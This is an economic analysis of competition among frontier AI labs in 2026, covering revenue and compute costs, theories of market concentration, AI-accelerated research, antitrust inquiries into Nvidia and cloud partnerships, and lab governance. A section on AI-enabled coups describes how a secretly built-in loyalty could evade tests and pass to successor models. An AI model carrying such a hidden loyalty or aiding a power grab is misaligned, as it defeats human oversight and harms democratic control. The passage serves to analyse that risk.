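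Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate. In the third quarter of 2026, the company had revenue of $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on compute. Its other costs were about $5.7 billion, excluding the charge for its donation programme. If half the compute went to inference, its gross margin was 71% and its fixed costs were about $43 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue of nearly $118 billion in September. With these figures, the formula gives two firms.

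The estimate is still two companies if inference takes only 40% of the compute, as it did in 2025. But it treats all of Anthropic's other costs as fixed, although some, such as sales costs, probably rise with revenue. It also leaves out what Google and others earn from their models.

More than two companies train models at or near the frontier because customers don't have to cover all the costs. Google, Meta and, to a lesser extent, SpaceX can pay from their other businesses. Investors also cover losses because they expect R to be much larger later. The formula therefore describes how many firms can last once investors want their money back.

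### When fixed costs grow with the market

The formula takes F as given, but labs choose how much to spend. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton distinguished exogenous sunk costs, which technology sets, from endogenous ones, which firms choose. A sugar refinery of efficient size is an exogenous cost. It costs much the same in a large country as in a small one, so a country that eats twice as much sugar has room for about twice as many refiners. Advertising and research are endogenous costs, because firms decide how much to spend on them to make customers prefer their product.

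A larger market makes this second kind of spending more worthwhile. If a better model wins an extra 5% of a $100 billion market at a 60% margin, it earns $3 billion of gross profit, so a lab could spend up to that much on the improvement. In a $200 billion market, the same improvement would be worth $6 billion. Rivals have to match the higher spending or lose customers, so the same few firms spend the extra revenue competing with each other.

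| Market revenue (US$ billion) | Fixed cost per firm (US$ billion) | Firms that can survive at a 60% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 4 |
| 200 | 15 | 8 |
| 200 | 30 | 4 |
| 200 | 45 | 2 |

Sutton tested the theory on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets could have many more competitors in industries where firms advertised little, such as salt and sugar, but a few firms kept a large share of any market where they advertised heavily, however big it was.

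Frontier AI resembles the second group, but the growth rates don't show clearly whether F is keeping up with R. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Compute spending was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic, so for a time revenue was growing faster than costs. But in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% while its compute spending rose by 77%. One quarter is weak evidence, especially as Anthropic paid a premium for short-term compute. However, its commitments for later years suggest that it intends to keep raising its spending as the market grows.

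Sutton's argument is weaker when customers want very different products, because a firm can do well in one niche without outspending everyone. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Monoliths* that AI could be such a market. They propose software that sends each query to the most suitable of many specialised models, so that a small developer could compete by building one very good model for law, for example. Several of the researchers work for Martian, which has an interest in such software. Most buyers have so far preferred general models, and OpenAI and Anthropic take 89% of AI startups' revenue.

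### The case for a natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it more cheaply than two or more could. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly. Training is a fixed cost, so the average cost per use falls as sales rise. In the example above, four firms together spend $60 billion a year developing models that do much the same things, while a single firm would spend $15 billion. But a single firm could charge far more, so customers might not benefit from the saving.

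Besides economies of scale, Vipra and Korinek name several barriers to entry:

- Economies of scope: one general model can write code, plan holidays and answer medical questions, so its owner can enter each new market cheaply.
- First-mover advantages, which a leader can keep if it invests heavily in products, marketing and distribution.
- Data, much of which belongs to large technology companies.
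- Compute, which they considered a serious barrier mainly for the largest models.
- Talent: a newcomer has to hire people from the leaders, and usually has to pay extra to persuade them to move.
- Intellectual property, mostly in the form of trade secrets.

They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where chips and engineers are easier to find.

The cases support talent and compute as barriers more strongly than first-mover advantage, data or trade secrets. OpenAI was the first mover, yet by September 2026 Anthropic had higher revenue. Anthropic also overtook Google and Meta without a social network or a search engine, even though both companies own enormous stores of personal and public data. Chinese labs have worked around many trade secrets within months. However, the lead researchers at all five of the new labs described above came from DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, and the leading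 labs tend to have the most compute.

### The case for a contestable market

Korinek and Vipra became more cautious after a year of rapid entry. At the end of 2023, products based on OpenAI's models had 69% of the generative AI market. Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence* that by November 2024, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4. The leading models were also close in quality. In a ranking based on users' votes, OpenAI's best model was 37 points ahead of Google's, which meant users would prefer the OpenAI model's answer about 55% of the time.

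Korinek and Vipra also found that AI lacks one of the forces that concentrated social networks, which depend on having other users. A person gains little when other people join ChatGPT. Users' data helps a lab improve its models, but if each extra batch helps less than the last, a smaller lab gains more from new data than the leader does. They still thought a shake-out was possible, as in earlier digital markets where many firms lost money until one or two were left. Rising costs (F in the formula above) reduce the number of firms a market can support, while growth in the market (R) increases it, and Korinek and Vipra did not know whether costs or the market would grow faster.

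Their best example of an open market is xAI, which had a top-three model within 17 months of its founding. They took this to show that anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts" can compete at the frontier.

In economics, contestability has a stricter meaning, which William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig set out in *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982). Even a monopolist has to keep its prices low if a rival can enter quickly, undercut it and leave without losing money. An airline could do this on a busy route, because it can move its planes elsewhere if the incumbent cuts fares.

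Frontier AI meets only part of this definition. xAI could recover much of what it spent on hardware by leasing chips to Anthropic while they were scarce, but it could not recover what it spent on research and training. An incumbent can also change its prices in a day, long before a newcomer has trained its first model.

A company that copied xAI's path now would also need far more money for the same result. SpaceX's AI business spent $15.8 billion on capital equipment in the second quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

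Prices are further evidence that competition has limits. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra reported a common view that the leading labs barely covered the cost of running their models, which is close to Bertrand competition. But in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's margin would have been 42% even if it had used all of its compute for inference. The chip shortage probably explains part of that margin, since a lab without spare capacity gains nothing by cutting prices.

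### What cheaper compute does to the leaders

Training a model to a fixed standard gets cheaper every year, but this does not necessarily let more companies reach the frontier. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of this trend, adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

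When training becomes more efficient, more companies can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and every company gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). If training becomes three times as efficient, a frontier model that used to cost $900 million costs $300 million, so a lab with $300 million can now build it. But a lab with $900 million can now build a model that would previously have cost $2.7 billion, so it stays ahead of the smaller lab.

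More companies therefore become able to build a model as good as last year's best, but the number that can build this year's best may not grow. The largest spenders also discover new abilities first, and for a time only they can sell them.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant and that everyone benefits equally from better methods. Dropping either assumption favours the leaders, who have raised their budgets fastest and increasingly keep their discoveries secret. A performance ceiling reduces their advantage. Software could read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so no amount of money buys a noticeable lead in that task today. But in a contest such as financial trading or a lawsuit, even a tiny advantage can decide who wins, so a lab that is slightly ahead may keep most of the customers.

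### Whether small budgets catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the leading companies' advantage will eventually shrink even if their budgets keep growing exponentially, because each increase in compute improves a model less than the one before.

Their measure of performance is loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text. Researchers have found that loss L falls with training compute C roughly as

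L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

No model can get below the 1.7, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers that both start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so the small developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year without extra spending. The leader also raises its budget about 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year. The researchers' formula gives the following results.

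| Years after the start | Leader's budget | Small developer's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 14 | $55 billion | 0.044 | 0.003 | 0.041 |

After ten years the leader spends about 340,000 times as much as the small developer, yet the gap is less than half what it was in the third year. By then both models are close to the floor, so the leader has little left to gain.

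In this model, a lab with a fixed budget is furthest behind about 3.3 years after that budget was the largest in the field, whatever its size. A lab that could never spend more than the $490 million that Grok 4's training run cost in 2025 would be furthest behind in late 2028. With an older estimate of how fast loss falls, this point comes after about ten years. Even if labs do converge, that could happen too late for a new lab that has to satisfy its investors in the meantime.

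Evidence of convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models that are cheap to run had come much closer to the best ones on a test of general knowledge, but their data on training budgets were inconclusive.

They also doubt that the result holds for newer training methods. A model that learns from practice tasks or from text it has generated is not just learning to match a fixed body of human writing, so the floor may not apply. And two models with almost the same average loss can differ greatly in ability. For instance, very little text requires arithmetic, so being much better at it barely lowers a model's average loss.

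Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the performance of leaders and followers always converges on measures with an upper limit, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%. On measures without a limit, it converges only if performance grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute). Performance on many unlimited measures grows faster than that, and on those the leader keeps its advantage permanently.

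The gap between two models can shrink on one measure and grow on another. Suppose a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it.

| | Follower's errors per step | Leader's errors per step | Gap in accuracy per step | Follower's task length at 50% success | Leader's task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 69 steps | 138 steps |
| Later | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.08 points | 693 steps | 3,465 steps |

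A customer who wants to hand over a whole project would find the leader's model five times as useful, though one who checks every step would hardly notice the difference between the later models. The leader's advantage is expensive, because halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much effective training compute.

Fogelson and colleagues add that some rewards depend only on rank. If a government gives a contract to whoever has the best model, the leader wins it however small its advantage. They also acknowledge that leaders may keep better algorithms to themselves, which would slow followers but not stop them from eventually catching up on any limited measure.

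The number of firms therefore depends on what customers will pay for. Sutton's spending race continues only while better models bring in more revenue. If most customers become satisfied with a model that many companies can build, the leaders will have less reason to raise F, and the frontier will have room for more firms or will matter less. That has not happened yet. The six leading Chinese companies are only months behind on most tests but earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Lower prices and open weights explain some of that difference, so only part of it can reflect what buyers will pay for quality.

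### The leaders' share of the world's compute

The theories so far assume that a company with enough money can buy compute. That may stop being true if the leaders take most of the supply. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The five labs with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total.

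These shares are uncertain partly because nobody knows how many chips were running. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

In an example from Epoch AI, if the two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples, their share grows by a third each year.

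| Years from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

Their share would rise from 15% to 63% in five years. Epoch AI calls the illustration naive, and it is more useful as a warning about growth rates than as a forecast. In the example, everyone else's share falls from 80% to 16%, but the world's compute grows 243-fold, so the others still end up with about 48 times as much compute as they started with. They could train much better models than today's and still fall far behind the leaders.

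Once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that for their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Otherwise the leaders' compute will grow more slowly, and followers may get a chance to catch up.

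### Whether AI research speeds up the leaders

A leader might escape these limits if its own models sped up its research. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. A lab with better internal models develops the next version sooner, and that version speeds up work on the one after it. If further progress doesn't become harder too quickly, the leader pulls away, and the market could end up with one dominant firm.

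The best evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test results, training compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

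Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many tests rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

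A leader that speeds up doesn't necessarily widen its lead, because followers may speed up too. Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader doubles its speed. If the follower continues at the old pace, a year later it is behind by 18 months of progress at that pace. If the follower also doubles its speed, it stays behind by the same amount of progress, but the leader now covers that distance in three months, so the follower's lag falls from six months to three.

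METR's data provide little evidence about which case is closer to the truth. The estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. That could mean Anthropic is accelerating more than its rivals, but METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

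Followers can get some of the same help, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models. A rival's engineers can use Claude to write code soon after Anthropic's own engineers do. But the leaders can use a new model internally before they release it, and they have more chips to run AI models as researchers and test their ideas. They also keep what they learn to themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did so to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

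The advantage may already have existed for some months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July 2026 had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Yet in December the best open-weight model was still only three months behind the best released models, though the lead held by the labs' unreleased models may have been growing.

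Most of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers, while research also involves choosing which questions to ask. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. On such a path, a three-month lead could be worth more than a lead of several years is today, and a well-funded rival might not have time to use its money.

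## Effects on competition and on the concentration of power

Shares, leases and guarantees tie most of the leading labs to a few suppliers. Competition authorities have been studying these ties since 2023, because such ties could raise prices or keep rivals out. Some researchers worry more that a company with far better AI than anyone else might become too powerful for a government to control.

### When a supplier owns part of its customer

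A cloud company or chipmaker that owns shares in one lab may profit from refusing to supply the others. Suppose a cloud company owns 15% of lab A and would earn $300 million by renting chips to lab B. If it refuses B, it loses the $300 million but gains 15% of any extra profit A makes from B's customers, so refusing is profitable only if A's profit rises by more than $2 billion. In a shortage, however, the cloud company can rent the same chips to someone else, so refusing B costs almost nothing and even a small stake in A can make it profitable.

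Authorities also ask what cloud companies learn about the AI developers they supply. A cloud company with its own models could use that information to compete with those developers, as Anthropic warns in its prospectus.

Spending obligations are a third concern. A lab that has promised to spend an investor's money on that investor's cloud has less left for other suppliers, so a competing supplier can lose the order even if it offers a better price.

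A partnership can remove an independent competitor. Nvidia already owns part of Reflection AI and has been in talks to take it over or invest more, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

### The American study of three partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to hand over documents even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. It used this power in January 2024 to study the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. It published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which also collects the publicly reported sums involved.

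| Partnership | Investment (US$ billion) | Cloud spending the lab promised (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 13.75 | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 8 | At least 4, not counting any promise tied to the latest 4 invested |
| Google and Anthropic | 2.55 | At least 3 |

Anthropic promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested in Anthropic. One cloud company noted internally that its risk was low because it could resell or use any equipment it had built for its partner.

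FTC staff found that at least one lab could not release a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. The lab also could not keep a substantially better model for its own service to attract customers away from the cloud. The cloud companies also received, to varying degrees, intellectual property, financial data and model performance data. Some agreements allowed the partners to place engineers in each other's companies.

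The staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, warned that such partnerships can "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". Two of the five commissioners dissented in part. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, took over from Khan a few days later. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) described AI as a possible driving force for innovation and growth.

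The worry about lock-in has partly eased since then, because OpenAI and Anthropic now each use several suppliers. But the obligations have grown much larger. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google was $121.3 billion by November 2026, about 40 times the figure in the FTC's table.

### Why Britain let the partnerships through

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined five AI deals under its merger rules. It can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, which can happen with a stake well below 50%. The target must also have enough British revenue, or the two companies must together supply at least a quarter of some market.

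| Deal | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024: outside its powers | Microsoft had no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024: cleared | Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: outside its powers | Anthropic's British revenue and the companies' market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: outside its powers | Google had no material influence |
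| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: outside its powers | Microsoft had influence from 2019 but had not moved up to control |

Only the Inflection decision provides much evidence about competition. In the other four cases, the CMA concluded that it lacked the power to review the deal, so it did not have to decide whether the deal harmed competition.

Some of those answers might be different today. The revenue threshold in the Amazon case was £70 million, and Britain has since raised it to £100 million. If British customers provide just 1% of Anthropic's revenue, that comes to about $680 million a year at the third-quarter rate, several times the new threshold. By the time a lab is large enough for an authority to review its partnership, the partnership may already be years old.

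### The inquiries into Nvidia

No authority had published a final decision against Nvidia's conduct in AI chips by early December 2026, but several were investigating.

| Authority | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other firms and how it sells chips | Under way, with no sign of criminal charges |
| US Justice Department | Purchase of Hugging Face for $12.9 billion | Asking questions; Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 |
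| US Justice Department | Licence for Groq's technology | Examining whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid review |
| France | Nvidia's conduct in AI chips | Close to the end in July, with no date for a decision |
| European Commission | Supply of chips | Has asked Nvidia for information |
| China | Conditions on the purchase of Mellanox | Preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025 |

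The American conduct investigation began under President Biden. Stan reports that it covers, among other things, whether Nvidia pressured buyers. The investigation was still going on in mid-November, according to a Semafor report relayed by DoNews, a Chinese technology site, in *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查* (2026). In the Hugging Face case, officials want to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to everyone, but it could still favour its own chips in less obvious ways, for example by making sure popular models run best on them.

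French investigators raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023. The following year France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, warned that the industry depended on Nvidia's CUDA software. The chief investigator said in July that the Nvidia investigation was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). On 4 December France hosted a meeting of G7 competition authorities on the supplies that AI developers need (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*).

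In December 2024 the European Commission approved without conditions Nvidia's takeover of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares out work among GPUs. In China, Nvidia could face fines and limits on its business, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Nvidia's February 2026 annual report.

Nvidia's financing may be the next subject of antitrust scrutiny. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reports that Nvidia put $17.5 billion into private companies' securities in its last fiscal year, up from $1.5 billion the year before. In August, LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported that Nvidia could face an antitrust lawsuit over its help for small cloud companies that buy its chips. The Ohio guarantee for OpenAI raises the antitrust issue most clearly, because Nvidia gives its support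 in exchange for near-exclusive use of its chips.

### Strong rivalry in a concentrated market

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Even if four AI labs split the market equally, the index would be 4 × 25² = 2,500.

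The revenue estimates for Anthropic, OpenAI and the six leading Chinese companies give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index score of about 4,350. They leave out Google, but if Google earned $25 billion a year from AI, the score would still be about 3,300. In the accelerator market, Nvidia's share of at least 60% contributes at least 3,600 points by itself.

Yet the labs compete hard. Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue, and prices have fallen sharply. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

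Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because costs fell too, and Anthropic's gross margin of at least 42% shows that its prices remain well above cost. Prices have also fallen most for older levels of quality, which many companies can match, while a customer who needs the best model has two or three sellers to choose from.

Competition among chipmakers is weaker, as Nvidia's even higher margin suggests, so Nvidia is a more natural target for regulators than the labs are. But the concentration index is a poor guide to Nvidia's deals with startups. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares. If Nvidia has 60% of a market and takes over a startup with 0.3%, the index rises by 36 points, and under the guidelines, regulators presume harm only when the rise exceeds 100. Groq's share was probably smaller than 0.3%. The deal may have ended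 Groq's chance of becoming a serious rival, which no index of current sales can measure.

### How a few companies could threaten democratic control

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) make the most detailed case that AI could help someone seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They note that nobody has ever seized or held a country alone, because a would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers. Many coups have failed because these people refused to cooperate. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work, so its owner would no longer need their consent.

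A head of state or company executive could openly order AI systems to follow only their instructions. Someone with enough access to training could also build in a secret loyalty that ordinary tests would miss. If those systems then helped train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, eventually to models that armies and ministries use.

The number of developers matters most for the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power. If AI speeds up AI research, one lab could pull far ahead of the others within months. A few people there might then have sole use of systems that can plan a campaign, break into computers or design weapons better than any opponent can. If several labs were at a similar level, the others could detect an attempt by one of them and help a government resist it.

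There are good reasons to doubt the final step. A coup requires control of weapons and buildings as well as capable AI, and a company has no army. A government can also cut off a data centre's power. In late 2026 the top labs' released models were close in capability, and the best open-weight model was three months behind. But Davidson and colleagues are at least as worried about leaders who already control weapons and buildings. A president working with one lab, or in charge of a single national AI project, would have capable AI too. Putting all frontier development under one government might therefore increase the danger of a coup, even though it was supposed to remove it.

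Companies could also gain too much influence without a coup. Vipra and Korinek expect a concentrated industry to have more success in shaping its own regulation. They add that if most of the economy relied on one or two models, a flaw in one of them could cause failures in many places at once. Both effects require only that the economy depend on a few companies, so they are more likely than a coup, though much less severe.

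### Why fewer developers might be safer

Vipra and Korinek also explain how concentration could improve safety. A lab with a comfortable lead has less reason to cut short its safety tests than one that fears losing customers to a faster rival. It would also bear more of the losses from an accident, because it would hold more of the market.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013) built a mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and a careless winner is more likely to cause a disaster. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when cutting corners affects the result more than skill does. Hostility between teams also increases the danger, as does knowing how capable the other teams are, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take risks.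 Publishing every lab's test results could therefore encourage risk-taking, although outside inspectors could still check the results in private.

Agreements are also easier to keep when fewer companies are involved. If each company has a 97% chance of keeping a promise, and the chances are independent, the chance that all of them keep it is 86% with five companies and 54% with twenty.

But having few developers doesn't prevent a race. Two companies that each believe the winner will take everything may race harder than ten that expect to share the market. Anthropic and OpenAI are now in roughly that position, with similar models and very large bills. The argument for few developers depends on one of them having a secure lead or on an enforceable agreement between them, and the possibility of an agreement has been tested more than once in late 2026.

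### The accord, the pacing proposal and the charge of capture

On 29 September 2026, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump, the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote in November. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

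Those six companies include the five labs with the most compute in Epoch AI's comparison and the main supplier of chips. In few other industries could an agreement among six companies cover so much of the leading edge. But the accord is voluntary, and its minimum standards for internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027. It shows that a few companies can quickly agree to be audited, though nobody yet knows whether one would delay a profitable model because of what an auditor found.

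In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. It would let the government block risky training and make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei had argued in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI moves far faster than political institutions. The wait would give those institutions some time to react.

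The 90-day wait is nearly as long as the 93 days by which the best Chinese open-weight model trailed in December. American labs could lose most of that lead if they made no progress during the wait while Chinese labs kept advancing. The actual loss would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the older model. But the plan works best if few capable labs remain outside it, and an American law can't bind Moonshot or DeepSeek.

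Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as accepting evaluators inside the company but making the rest of the plan conditional on the whole industry taking part. The reasons are legal as well as commercial. American antitrust law protects customers from collusion by forbidding competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. This makes it harder for labs to slow down together, because a private pact to delay better models could look like a cartel. A law would remove that risk.

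David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. The term describes rules that end up serving the industry they are supposed to control. One version of the charge is that big companies want rules only they can afford. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate but 5% of Mistral's $400 million. An exemption for labs that spend little on training would solve most of this problem. The waiting period would hurt the leaders most, since they have the strongest unreleased models to build with, so a company trying to keep others out would have little reason to choose it.

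There is better evidence that labs try to weaken rules. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Amodei's November plan is stricter, at least in outline. The wording Anthropic supports when Congress starts to negotiate will be stronger evidence than either document.

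### Who can constrain Anthropic

Anthropic's public shareholders have almost no say in how it is run. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. On nearly everything else, a single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. The seven founders hold that share through a joint company, according to Fortune's October report on the share structure.

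The founders keep this vote even if they give away most of their ordinary shares, as each has pledged to do. If they owned 10% of the company together and gave away 80% of that, they would keep 2% of its value and a majority of its votes. This control could protect a costly safety decision from impatient investors, but it would protect a reckless decision just as well.

The trust is the main internal check, but a limited one. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than one focused on AI safety. The founders lose their special vote once fewer than three of them have remained in the joint company for 90 days, and the trust would then largely run Anthropic.

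Formal voting power may also matter less than the support of staff. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Employees can also push for caution. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. But the OpenAI case suggests that staff with valuable shares may resist a decision that threatens the company's growth.

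Suppliers have more practical power over Anthropic than shareholders do, because they decide how many chips to offer it. But suppliers and lenders want it to keep growing so that it can pay them. If it stopped selling its models for a quarter, it would lose about $17 billion of revenue and still owe almost $18 billion under its existing commitments. After its listing, it had enough cash to survive such a pause, but no lender or supplier has a financial reason to ask for one.

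Only governments can stop a company from training a model that is profitable but dangerous, and they have their own conflict of interest because they also want their country's labs to win. When Reuters asked about the Hugging Face inquiry, the Justice Department declined to comment but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", according to Stan.

### What the remedies would cost and change

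Merger control is the cheapest remedy for taxpayers, and it has worked against Nvidia before. The company gave up its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022, after the FTC sued to stop it. Governments could extend the rules to make companies report deals in which they license a startup's technology and hire its leaders. A 30-day wait would do little harm, but a ban would do more, because investors in failed labs recover money through such deals. Even a ban would apply only to future deals, so it would not reduce Nvidia's existing market share.

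Non-discrimination rules would regulate suppliers directly. Vipra and Korinek suggest regulating the most advanced models somewhat like public utilities, with equal access for customers, and a government could apply the same idea to chips and cloud computing. A regulator could check fairly easily that prices are equal, but checking for equal treatment in a shortage would be much harder. If a chipmaker has a million chips and orders for two million, it could fill half of each order, but buyers would soon learn to order twice what they need. A small lab that couldn't afford inflated orders would gain little from the rules.

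China tried a rule of this kind in 2020, when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox on seven conditions. The published ones required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026). Two others stayed confidential. The later dispute over Nvidia's weaker chips for China shows that a supply rule can fail when another government has the power to forbid the supply.

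Narrower rules would be easier to enforce. An authority could bar suppliers from using a customer's data to develop their own models, and bar Nvidia from demanding exclusivity in return for credit support. OpenAI could then install its own chips at the Ohio site. Nvidia might respond by offering smaller guarantees, which would affect the labs with the weakest credit first.

Public computing is the most expensive option. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans to build seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. That is roughly $35 billion, or what Anthropic would spend on compute in 11 months at its third-quarter rate. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the budget would buy about 0.9 gigawatts. The seven sites would together have about 850,000 H100e, or about 120,000 each,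 if they had as much computing power per gigawatt as OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

One such site could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 140 days. That capacity would be valuable to universities, startups and outside safety researchers, who otherwise have to rent computing power from the companies they study or compete with. The site alone would not create a European frontier lab, because a lab also needs money for experiments, staff and serving customers. If the Commission divided the capacity among hundreds of users, none could train a frontier model. Giving most of it to one company might bring that company closer to the frontier, but would use public money to favor it over its competitors.

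If the gigafactories bought Nvidia's chips, they would also do little to reduce Europe's dependence on the company, and about three-quarters of what they spent on the chips would become Nvidia's gross profit.
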